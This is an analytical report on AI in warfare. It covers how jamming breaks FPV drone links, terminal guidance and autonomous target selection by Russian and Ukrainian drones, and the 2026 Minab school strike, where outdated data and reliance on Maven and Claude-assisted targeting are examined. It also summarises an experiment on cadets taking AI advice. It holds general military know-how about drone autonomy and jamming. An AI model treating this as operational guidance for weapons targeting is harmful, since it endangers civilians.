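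The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge that the pilot flies into the target using video from its camera. Drones of all kinds carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's mid-2026 paper *Defining Autonomy*.

### How the link fails

An FPV pilot depends on two radio signals, one that brings video back and one that carries steering commands out. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The jammer has the advantage near the target because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the noise arrives 2,500 times stronger than the commands. The pilot may still see the video for a while but can't steer. Jamming the video as well takes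 more power, because the noise has to reach the pilot's antenna.

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres, and use large generators to jam much wider areas. These details come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. Ukrainian jammers also cut off Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who then commanded the country's Unmanned Systems Forces.

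Links also fail without jamming. As a drone descends towards its target, a hill or a row of houses can block the signal. The Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy and used by Ukrainian forces, communicates through a Starlink terminal and can lose its satellite connection in a steep dive, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

The radio link is least reliable in the last part of the flight, when the pilot most needs it. Most drones that lose the link crash or drift off course, according to CSIS. For more of them to reach their targets, someone has to decide before launch what a drone will do once the link fails.

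### The pilot picks, the software finishes

The smallest step towards autonomy is terminal guidance. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and switches on the target lock. The software steers the drone towards the selected point. The pilot can still adjust the aim slightly while the radio link holds, and the attack continues if it fails. When the pilot flips a switch, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law puts a red square around the chosen target, such as a truck, and takes over the flying.

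Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood aircraft that at first cost about $300, has a similar function. Its software follows a moving object that contrasts with the background but does not classify it (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). The software would follow a tractor as readily as a tank, so the pilot alone judges whether the object is a tank.

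Russia and Ukraine both use terminal guidance routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an October 2026 article based on a New York Times investigation. All of Russia's mass-produced Molniya drones have basic AI functions, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

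Some claims about terminal guidance are doubtful. The maker of Russia's more expensive Lancet drone has credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that the flight path in the video looked more like a person was steering to the end.

### The software picks

In the next step, operators choose an area and a type of target, and the software selects the object. Russia has used at least one drone model built to work this way, the V2U. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, but those from October and November had no communications equipment, only a computer able to run image-recognition software. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U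 autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

The best-documented attack took place in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One drone's software selected a target there, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people who were sheltering. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

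Investigators found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for reaching an operator. They say in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* that people sent the drone to the general area and that it selected its precise target on arrival. The evidence is unusually good because the small Nvidia computers on board were unencrypted. Specialists could read the object-recognition code, as Katola (2026) also reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, and see which kinds of object the drone was built to attack, but it is still an inference that the drone chose the tanks.

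Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. She had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in an April 2026 paper, so the new element is presumably the readable code. Bondar also wrote CSIS's 2025 paper on Ukraine and co-wrote its mid-2026 one, so one analyst's sources underlie much of what is publicly known.

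The mid-2026 paper argues that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia's V2U comes closest. That standard requires a drone to plan its own route and method of attack when given only a goal. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon requires less, and the Zaporizhzhia drone met it if, as the investigators say, it chose its own target.

There are many claims about Ukraine but no comparable evidence. Ukraine said that some drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, used AI to continue towards their targets after losing contact. That could mean terminal guidance or a stored route. A Ukrainian expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI selecting targets in almost every published video of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, but videos rarely show who chose the target. The Atlantic reported a plan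 to send 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow's airports. Its two anonymous sources said the drones could identify targets despite jamming, but a presidential official denied that the project existed (Thomas, 2026, *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*).

The difference between the two countries may partly reflect how much investigators can learn from wrecked drones. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, so a wrecked Ukrainian drone might reveal much less than the ones in Zaporizhzhia did.

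Drones that navigate without satellites are easy to mistake for drones that choose targets. Russia's Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed, can now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). A planner chooses the destination. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov says that jamming over Kyiv stops Shaheds that rely on radio or GPS but not autonomous ones. "Autonomous" may mean only that these drones navigate by images.

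### Drones that share out targets

A group of drones could also divide targets among themselves. In the closest reported case, from May 2025, seven V2Us are said to have left their planned route near a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Their wings had distinctive painted markings, which the onboard cameras may use to tell one drone from another. Bondar acknowledges that she cannot confirm this interpretation. Seven drones with the same software and the same view might also circle and attack without coordinating.

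The evidence for swarms is thinner. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted them since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that anyone has fielded them, and the Ukrainian soldiers she asked had not seen any. CSIS knew only of small Ukrainian experiments in early 2025. The public record therefore supports the claims that both armies use terminal guidance and that Russian drones select targets, but it is still only a claim that either army's drones divide targets among themselves.

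### What the hit rates measure

The most quoted hit rates come from CSIS's interviews for the 2025 paper. Drones hit their targets around 10 to 20% of the time without terminal guidance and around 70 to 80% with it. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these estimates, which they based on experience. Nobody compared the two kinds of drone in a controlled trial, and crews may save the guided drones for better opportunities.

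CSIS says terminal guidance improves the hit rate three to four times, although its own ranges imply an improvement of anywhere from three and a half to eight times. Front-line operators told its researchers that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time, a rate that terminal guidance would roughly double.

The Fourth Law sells its module from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. In tests in September 2026, the defence ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Hindustan Times does not report how many drones met this standard.

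The ministry counted successes but not failures, so its tenfold increase may largely reflect a bigger supply of guided drones. Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, out of nearly two million drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

Even a perfect hit rate would not show whether pilots had chosen the right targets. In the interviews, a "hit" means that the drone came within what operators call a reasonable radius of the object. A drone that flies into a farmer's truck counts as a hit if the pilot locked on to the truck.

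### Who authorises the attack

A typical strike team on either side has three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensors and the jamming, and an engineer who prepares the explosive. According to CSIS, a commander decides whether to attack. Little public detail exists on how senior that commander must be or whether one approval can cover several targets. In early 2025 Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon.

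A commander can approve the specific object a drone will attack if the drone uses terminal guidance, but only a category of target and an area if the drone searches for targets itself. A commander who approves a search is in much the same position as someone who releases a weapon over a city to hunt for white vans.

Ukrainian officials say that a person remains in control. The defence ministry said in September that a human makes the decision to use the technology, but that would also be true of the Russians who launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said of those drones that "Machines are making decisions to strike." The drones did select which object to hit, but people had decided to send them, armed, to a petrol station in a city.

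Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, makes a stronger claim than the ministry. He told Business Insider that every system now deployed keeps significant human involvement, and El HuffPost reports that this applies especially to the choice of target. He has experience with drones, but one soldier can't know what every unit does. He also called target lock "quite useful" because pilots often lose the signal just before impact.

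Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told CSIS that the company hopes a pilot will need only to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then fly there, bomb a target and return in radio silence. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, is working towards drones that find and destroy targets within a set zone. Ukraine's army wants to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more of them, but officers told CSIS that they intend to have people decide whether to attack. These aims conflict if the drone finds its target while out of radio contact.

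Some Ukrainian experts doubt that drones will stop needing pilots soon. One told UNN that a drone left to fly 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops. He would have the pilot guide it to the target area and let it search by itself only if contact then fails. This would keep the pilot involved for most of the flight, but the software might still make the final choice.

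### Forty seconds

Suppose a pilot locks on to a truck from 1,000 metres away and the link fails at that moment. At 25 metres a second, the drone will fly for another 40 seconds, during which nobody can call it off.

The table shows how far people and cars can move in the meantime. According to CSIS's interviews, recognition software used to work at about 300 metres. It now works at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in good conditions.

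| Distance to target when the link fails | Time to impact at 25 metres a second | How far a person walks | How far a car drives at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 12 seconds | about 17 metres | about 170 metres |
| 1,000 metres | 40 seconds | about 55 metres | about 560 metres |
| 2,000 metres | 80 seconds | about 110 metres | about 1,100 metres |

Pilots want to lock on from far away so that they can choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area. Better software lets them lock on from farther away, which lengthens the time the drone flies without human control. The earlier they choose the target, the older their information is at impact.

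In 40 seconds, the truck's crew may climb out and raise their hands, an ambulance may stop beside it, or a neighbouring unit may call to say that the truck is Ukrainian. The pilot may then have a legal duty to cancel the attack but no way to do it. Even with a working link, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, so the pilot may be unable to cancel the attack in the last 50 to 75 metres.

Once the radio link fails, an operator can't call back a drone, just as a gunner can't call back a howitzer shell, which can fly for 40 seconds or more. Defenders of terminal guidance can point to this similarity, but a drone follows an object, whereas a shell lands near the place the gunner chose. If a truck drives off a field track and parks outside a school, a drone locked onto it will follow it there, while a shell fired at the truck would still hit the track.

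### An open front line and a town street

On an open stretch of front line, most of the risks in those 40 seconds are small. A tank in a field between two armies is plainly military, and few civilians are nearby or likely to pass. If the software loses the tank behind smoke, it may lock on to a wreck instead, and a drone that misses usually hits soil. The main dangers are to surrendering soldiers and to friendly vehicles, which may be the same model as the target because both armies use Soviet designs.

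A town street is much worse, even if the pilot chose the right target. Suppose the target is a van carrying soldiers, which passes behind a tram, and another van comes out in front. Software that follows shape and contrast may switch to the second van, and the pilot can no longer see the video to notice the mistake. A pedestrian outside the camera's view at lock-on can walk 55 metres and be next to the van at impact. Targets are also harder to tell from civilians in a city, as they were in Gaza.

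Misses also matter more when the link has failed, because the pilot can no longer call off the attack. The three people in Zaporizhzhia died because the drone missed its probable target and hit the building beside it. A pilot with a working link might also have missed, but might have pulled away after seeing people near the wall.

Terminal guidance has one advantage for civilians. Crews told CSIS that they now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Every drone that fails drops an explosive charge somewhere, so if the target will be attacked anyway, fewer failures may mean fewer stray explosions. Because this benefit comes from accurate flying, it is not a reason to let the software choose the target.

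### Flying on a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass thread as it flies. The thread carries video and commands as light, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can watch and turn the drone away until the last moment.

Russia was the first to make large-scale use of these drones, which keep the pilot connected despite jamming. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and its mix may not be typical. Even so, a large combat force facing heavy jamming has mostly chosen to keep its pilots connected.

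The cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. The cable can also snag on trees and power lines or break in a sharp turn. Common models carry roughly 10 to 20 kilometres of it, and longer spools weigh more. The Molniya-2 can reach 80 kilometres, and Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi has attacked refineries more than 1,000 kilometres away, which is too far for any cable.

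People can also make bad decisions when the connection is good. The gunship crew over Kunduz had a working radio and more than an hour of video, but still attacked a hospital.

### Does jamming make autonomy unavoidable?

Pilots can sometimes keep control of a drone despite jamming, although supporters of autonomous drones argue that jamming makes autonomy necessary because a drone that depends on its pilot will fail. One method is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Another is to relay the signal between nearby drones, which Russia began doing in 2025 and relied on more after SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. The VGI-9 also has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed zone, so the pilot can take over again on the other side and then choose a target. When the jammer is next to the target,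 the pilot can't regain control before the attack.

The simplest alternative is to abort when the link fails. The software could turn the drone away, or disarm it and bring it down on open ground. Engineers could also set the drone to continue only if the link fails in the last second or two. An abort rule would waste drones, but a cheap one costs a few hundred dollars, so the missed attack usually matters more than the lost drone.

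In an invented example, 60 of 100 drones lose their radio link in the last kilometre. When pilots fly by hand, the other 40 drones score 15 hits. With terminal guidance, 75 of the 100 hit. If drones with terminal guidance must abort when they lose the link, only 40 can attack, and at the same 75% rate they score 30 hits. That is 45 fewer hits than without the abort rule, but still twice as many as flying by hand. Terminal guidance improves the hit rate even when the link holds because it also helps with unskilled pilots, delayed video and moving targets.

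But once Russian units knew that Ukrainian drones turned away when jammed, they would put a jammer on every vehicle, and the 30 hits might fall towards zero. An army that is short of soldiers and under attack will not accept this on an open front, where letting a locked drone continue endangers few civilians. The case for aborting is much stronger in a town, where the same 40 seconds are more dangerous and the target is seldom worth as much as the people around it. A commander could set the rule for each area before launch.

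A person can still choose the target in these attacks. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses it before the link fails, and planners choose fixed targets deep in Russia days ahead. One Lyutyi operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page mission plan with satellite images of the target and details of the air defences. The exception is moving targets that are too far away for a cable and out of reach of any relay, such as supply trucks far behind the front. If jamming cuts the radio link there, an army must either let the software select a truck or leave the trucks alone.

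The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia does not move, so planners could have marked its fuel tanks on an image before launch. A person would then have chosen what the drone aimed at, although it might still have missed, and nobody could have called it off because it had no antenna.

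## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. American targeting records still listed the building as part of the base, the kind of fixed target that planners can study for months before a war.

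There is no public evidence that AI picked out the school, though many people immediately suspected it because US forces had prepared the opening strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. It is harder to tell whether the software, and the pace of strikes it made possible, kept people from noticing a years-old mistake.

### The morning of 28 February

Staff at the school learned that the war had begun, dismissed the pupils and started calling parents. Many parents had half an hour or less to get there, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war. A teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. She said the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had taken some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second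 missile struck there. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes rather than two.

The missiles that hit the school were aimed at it, not at the base next door. Officers at US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data in which the school building was labelled as a military target, according to preliminary military findings reported by The New York Times (2026) on 11 March. Other weapons hit the surrounding compound. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

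According to Airwars, the governor of Minab announced within hours of the strike that 51 pupils had died, and the next day the education ministry announced 149. By 11 March, The New York Times was citing a toll of at least 175 from Iranian officials. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026), from late March, refers to "a reported 168" victims. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the official figure from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars, whose earlier minimum was 152, has since identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead, including about 120 children, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

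AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) said that the agency could not reach the site to verify the toll because foreign media need explicit permission from the Iranian authorities. The counts therefore depend heavily on Iranian officials, local media and the families. But the later counts agree closely, and Airwars looked for independent sources for each name.

### An unpublished inquiry and a UN finding

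Officials involved in the military's internal inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. The Los Angeles Times also ran Bloomberg's investigation, as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry in March and promised Congress transparency in May. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages.

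The Pentagon had not published its report when Bloomberg's investigation came out in September, although the officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has released anything since. Almost everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed people, and some of them may have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. For example, an officer might rather blame software or staff cuts than a colleague.

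President Donald Trump said in March that Iran had carried out the strike. In July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the attack, the U.S. government had neither accepted blame nor published findings.

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran went further than the leaked American findings, saying there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target was more than negligence because the attackers were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission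 finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The charge of recklessness depends on what the people who approved the target knew. According to the officials cited by the Los Angeles Times, some Central Command staff expected Maven to warn them about stale information. If so, they knew that information could be stale, which supports the charge. But they also believed Maven was checking for it, and mistakenly relying on a safeguard looks more like negligence. Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell whether those staff approved the school as a target.

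The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The preliminary American findings, as The New York Times described them in March, mention only outdated data about the building. Both could be true, for instance if someone expected the commander at the base and the old records counted the school as part of it. But a report about a commander would be new information, which someone could have checked separately. It would also explain some of the hurry, since the commander might leave.

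### How a school stayed on the target list

Between 2013 and 2016, workers fenced the building off from the base, removed nearby watchtowers and opened three public entrances. The entrances date from between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website for years. Its exact opening date is unclear, and officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school.

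At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the military's main target database, MIDB, so the note never reached the people planning strikes. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

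The Decoder also cites a report that the military's imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the pitch and painted walls were already there. The imagery's age therefore explains less than it seems to, because a newer picture would have shown much the same thing. A reviewer who already believed the building was part of a base might not have found a football pitch odd, since soldiers play football too. The clearest sign was the change over time, which a reviewer could see only by comparing a recent picture with one from before 2013.

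Former military officials described the normal procedure to Reed Albergotti of Semafor. The compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list that the military had compiled over decades and lawyers had examined. People would have reviewed the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had spotted an anomaly, they would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, found no indication of whether anyone had asked for one. A weakness of this procedure is that the computer looks for changes only after a person has become suspicious.

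American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check whether the information behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting.

The DIA had also paid less attention to the Guard's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Then the Trump administration made Iran's naval forces a leading target of the war, partly to stop them interfering with shipping. Commanders were then relying on records that the DIA had treated as a low priority. Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators were still trying to establish why this had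 not happened.

### What Maven and Claude did

Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and lets staff work on a target from the first intelligence to the order to strike. Before the war, Central Command's staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the old classification, along with other potential targets. The site was on the resulting list of targets recommended for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, including judging how well each target served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes.

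The public accounts do not explain how Maven ranked the site. But if a program scores each site by how much its loss would help paralyse the Guard's navy, a school mislabelled as a naval facility will score well. A better ranking method would not help, because the mistake is in the label. The analyst's note would help, but it is not publicly known whether the tool that held it was among Maven's sources.

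In another use of Maven, image recognition puts a yellow box around a van on a live video feed. Albergotti reports that the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was known and stationary, so image recognition probably had no part in finding it.

The US military used Anthropic's Claude alongside Maven, although hours before the first strikes Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it, after a dispute with the company. Accounts of what Claude did differ. The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder said that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Wall Street Journal listed its uses as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", and The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But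 how, exactly?* (2026) pointed out that nobody has disclosed what this meant in practice. Some of the disagreement may be about words, since "points of interest" and suggested targets could be the same thing.

There is no public evidence that Claude handled the Minab entry. The military had listed the site years earlier, so Claude was not needed to find it, though it might have summarised the file or helped to rank it. It is also unclear whether Maven displayed the age of the imagery or how long anyone looked at the entry.

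Cooper said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, as quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* found no evidence in the available reporting that an AI system had decided to attack a school. Cooper's statement is probably true of Minab, but it doesn't explain much, because the person who made the final decision seems to have had the same wrong label as everybody else.

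Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. Palantir could therefore be right about its contract even if officers using Maven believed the company was responsible for both. Several former senior officers worked for Palantir, and some had access to Central Command's headquarters, where they kept the software running and were available to answer questions.

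Within about seven months of the strike, Palantir built tools into Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. But this is one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't include figures for how many errors the tools miss or how many sound targets they flag. The tools might not have caught the Minab error unless they had access to the 2019 note, newer images or the school's website.

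### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone had to consider each target.

The time available for review depends on how many teams share the work and when they start. The table assumes 1,000 targets and teams that work 24 hours a day.

| Teams working in parallel | Time per target if all reviews take place in 24 hours | Time per target if reviews take place over seven days |
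|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 8 hours 24 minutes |

The number of teams and the number of days are not public. Analysts had listed many of the fixed targets long before the war, so they could have had months to work on some of them. But the officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming assault, made in the last days of February, left less time to finalise targets. There could therefore have been anywhere from a few minutes to several hours for the last look at Minab.

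Some checks would have fitted into even a short period. If it takes ten minutes to compare an old satellite picture with a new one and search for the place on a public map, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about two working days for ten people. If a proper study of the civilians around each target took one working day, the same ten people would need 100 working days, and commanders would have to either choose which targets to study or reduce the number they struck.

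The total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The average after the first day was therefore a little over 400 a day, or one every three and a half minutes. The first day may have been faster because staff had prepared many of its targets in advance.

The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and it had reason to strike ships and missiles early, because an enemy who survives the first hours can disperse them. But the strike on a building next to a base could have waited a day for someone to check the building. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the military uses AI targeting systems mainly to produce as many potentially valuable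 targets as possible.

### One person left on the civilian-harm team

The Pentagon once had teams that worked to reduce civilian harm. The Biden administration built them up after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians because of a mistaken identification. The teams mapped the civilian surroundings of targets, estimated whether civilians were present and worked out ways to attack that put them at less risk.

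Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of this. Several teams lost about 90% of their people, leaving fewer than 20, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. At ten minutes per target, that person would have needed about four working weeks to check the first day's list.

Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations, so even a larger team might not have reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory.

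The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but it might have. An analyst confirming a naval facility looks for signs of the navy, which the base next door had in plenty, while one trying to locate civilians would probably look for schools nearby. This school had a website and, as Albergotti notes, an entry in Iranian business listings. The cuts were a political choice unrelated to AI, but they matter for judging AI because Central Command lost people who might have caught such an error while some of its staff were expecting software to catch it.

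### An old database failure?

The strike might have happened even without AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

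The best precedent is from 1999, during the Kosovo war, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because "our work force has been spread thin". AI played no part in the bombing, or in the 2015 gunship attack on a hospital in Kunduz, where the records were correct but the crew never received them.

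The repeated reviews of the Minab building also support this reading. They failed in peacetime, without a deadline of a few days, so more time would not necessarily have helped. If each reviewer started from the label in the database and looked for reasons to change it, five reviews might have been little better than one.

### Or a check that the tempo removed?

Others accept that the database was wrong but ask why nobody caught the error before the strike. A wrong entry can stay in a database for ten years without hurting anyone, and according to officials in the Los Angeles Times, this one became deadly because of an order to strike on a huge scale, shortened preparation, missing civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on AI. Their account deserves more weight than that of the sources who said in March that AI was not to blame, because these officials spoke later and were directly involved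 in the full inquiry. But they are anonymous, and they did not say how much each factor contributed.

AI is only part of that list. The administration ordered the assault, and Hegseth cut the staff. Software presumably made it easier to order 1,000 strikes in a day, since planners who needed hours for each target list would have struggled to plan that many. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites The Washington Post's judgement that AI helped the military reach this number. But a slower force might still have attacked this compound on the first day, because the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Extra time would have saved the school only if someone had used it to question the label.

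More strikes also cause more deaths from old database errors. Nobody has published a real error rate, but if one entry in 200 (an invented figure) wrongly listed a civilian building as military, a force that attacked 20 targets would have about a 10% chance of hitting at least one such building. A force that attacked 1,000 would hit five on average. To keep the expected number of mistakes the same as with 20 strikes, its commander would need a database with one-fiftieth the error rate. The American database had reportedly held entries on Syria that were ten or 20 years old.

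The most specific evidence against AI concerns what people expected of it. In the Belgrade case, planners wrongly assumed that the CIA had checked the target. At Central Command, some staff assumed that Maven would warn them. Both groups took a check for granted, but the Belgrade planners could have phoned a CIA analyst to ask what had been checked. When a program gives no warning, it may have checked and found nothing wrong, or it may never have checked. Staff could not tell which from the screen unless someone had told them what Maven was built to do.

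On the present evidence, the outdated database is the better-established cause. A corrected entry would have prevented the strike on the school at any pace of targeting, whereas it is only plausible that a slower pace or a more sceptical use of Maven would have done so. This does not show that the strike would have happened without AI, because the staff who trusted Maven might otherwise have checked the target themselves. Maven may well keep a record of who opened the Minab entry, when, and what was on the screen. In 1988, the data tapes of the Vincennes showed within weeks that the airliner had been climbing. Maven's record could similarly show how long anyone looked at the school, but the Pentagon would have to release it.

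## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

Before the Minab strike, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence. In Gaza, one Israeli officer spent about 20 seconds on each target that software had suggested. Both armies counted on people to catch the software's mistakes. In combat, it is seldom clear how often people do, because someone would have to check afterward which approved targets were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can count the mistakes that people miss.

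### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets took an online survey in May 2025 as part of a compulsory course on international relations. The survey took most of them about 12 minutes and earned them 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers selected the members of the public from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

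All participants did the same task, deciding whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They did five practice rounds with no time limit, in which they were given the right answer, and then ten real rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and in the harder rounds one of the three features was hidden completely.

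After the participant answered, an adviser usually gave a second opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description. In the few rounds without advice, the first answer stood.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
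|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice, from a human or AI | 14% | 23% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which the participant switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

(The text of the paper gives lower rates for changed answers, 6.5% and 11.6%, and does not explain the difference. On either set of numbers, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.)

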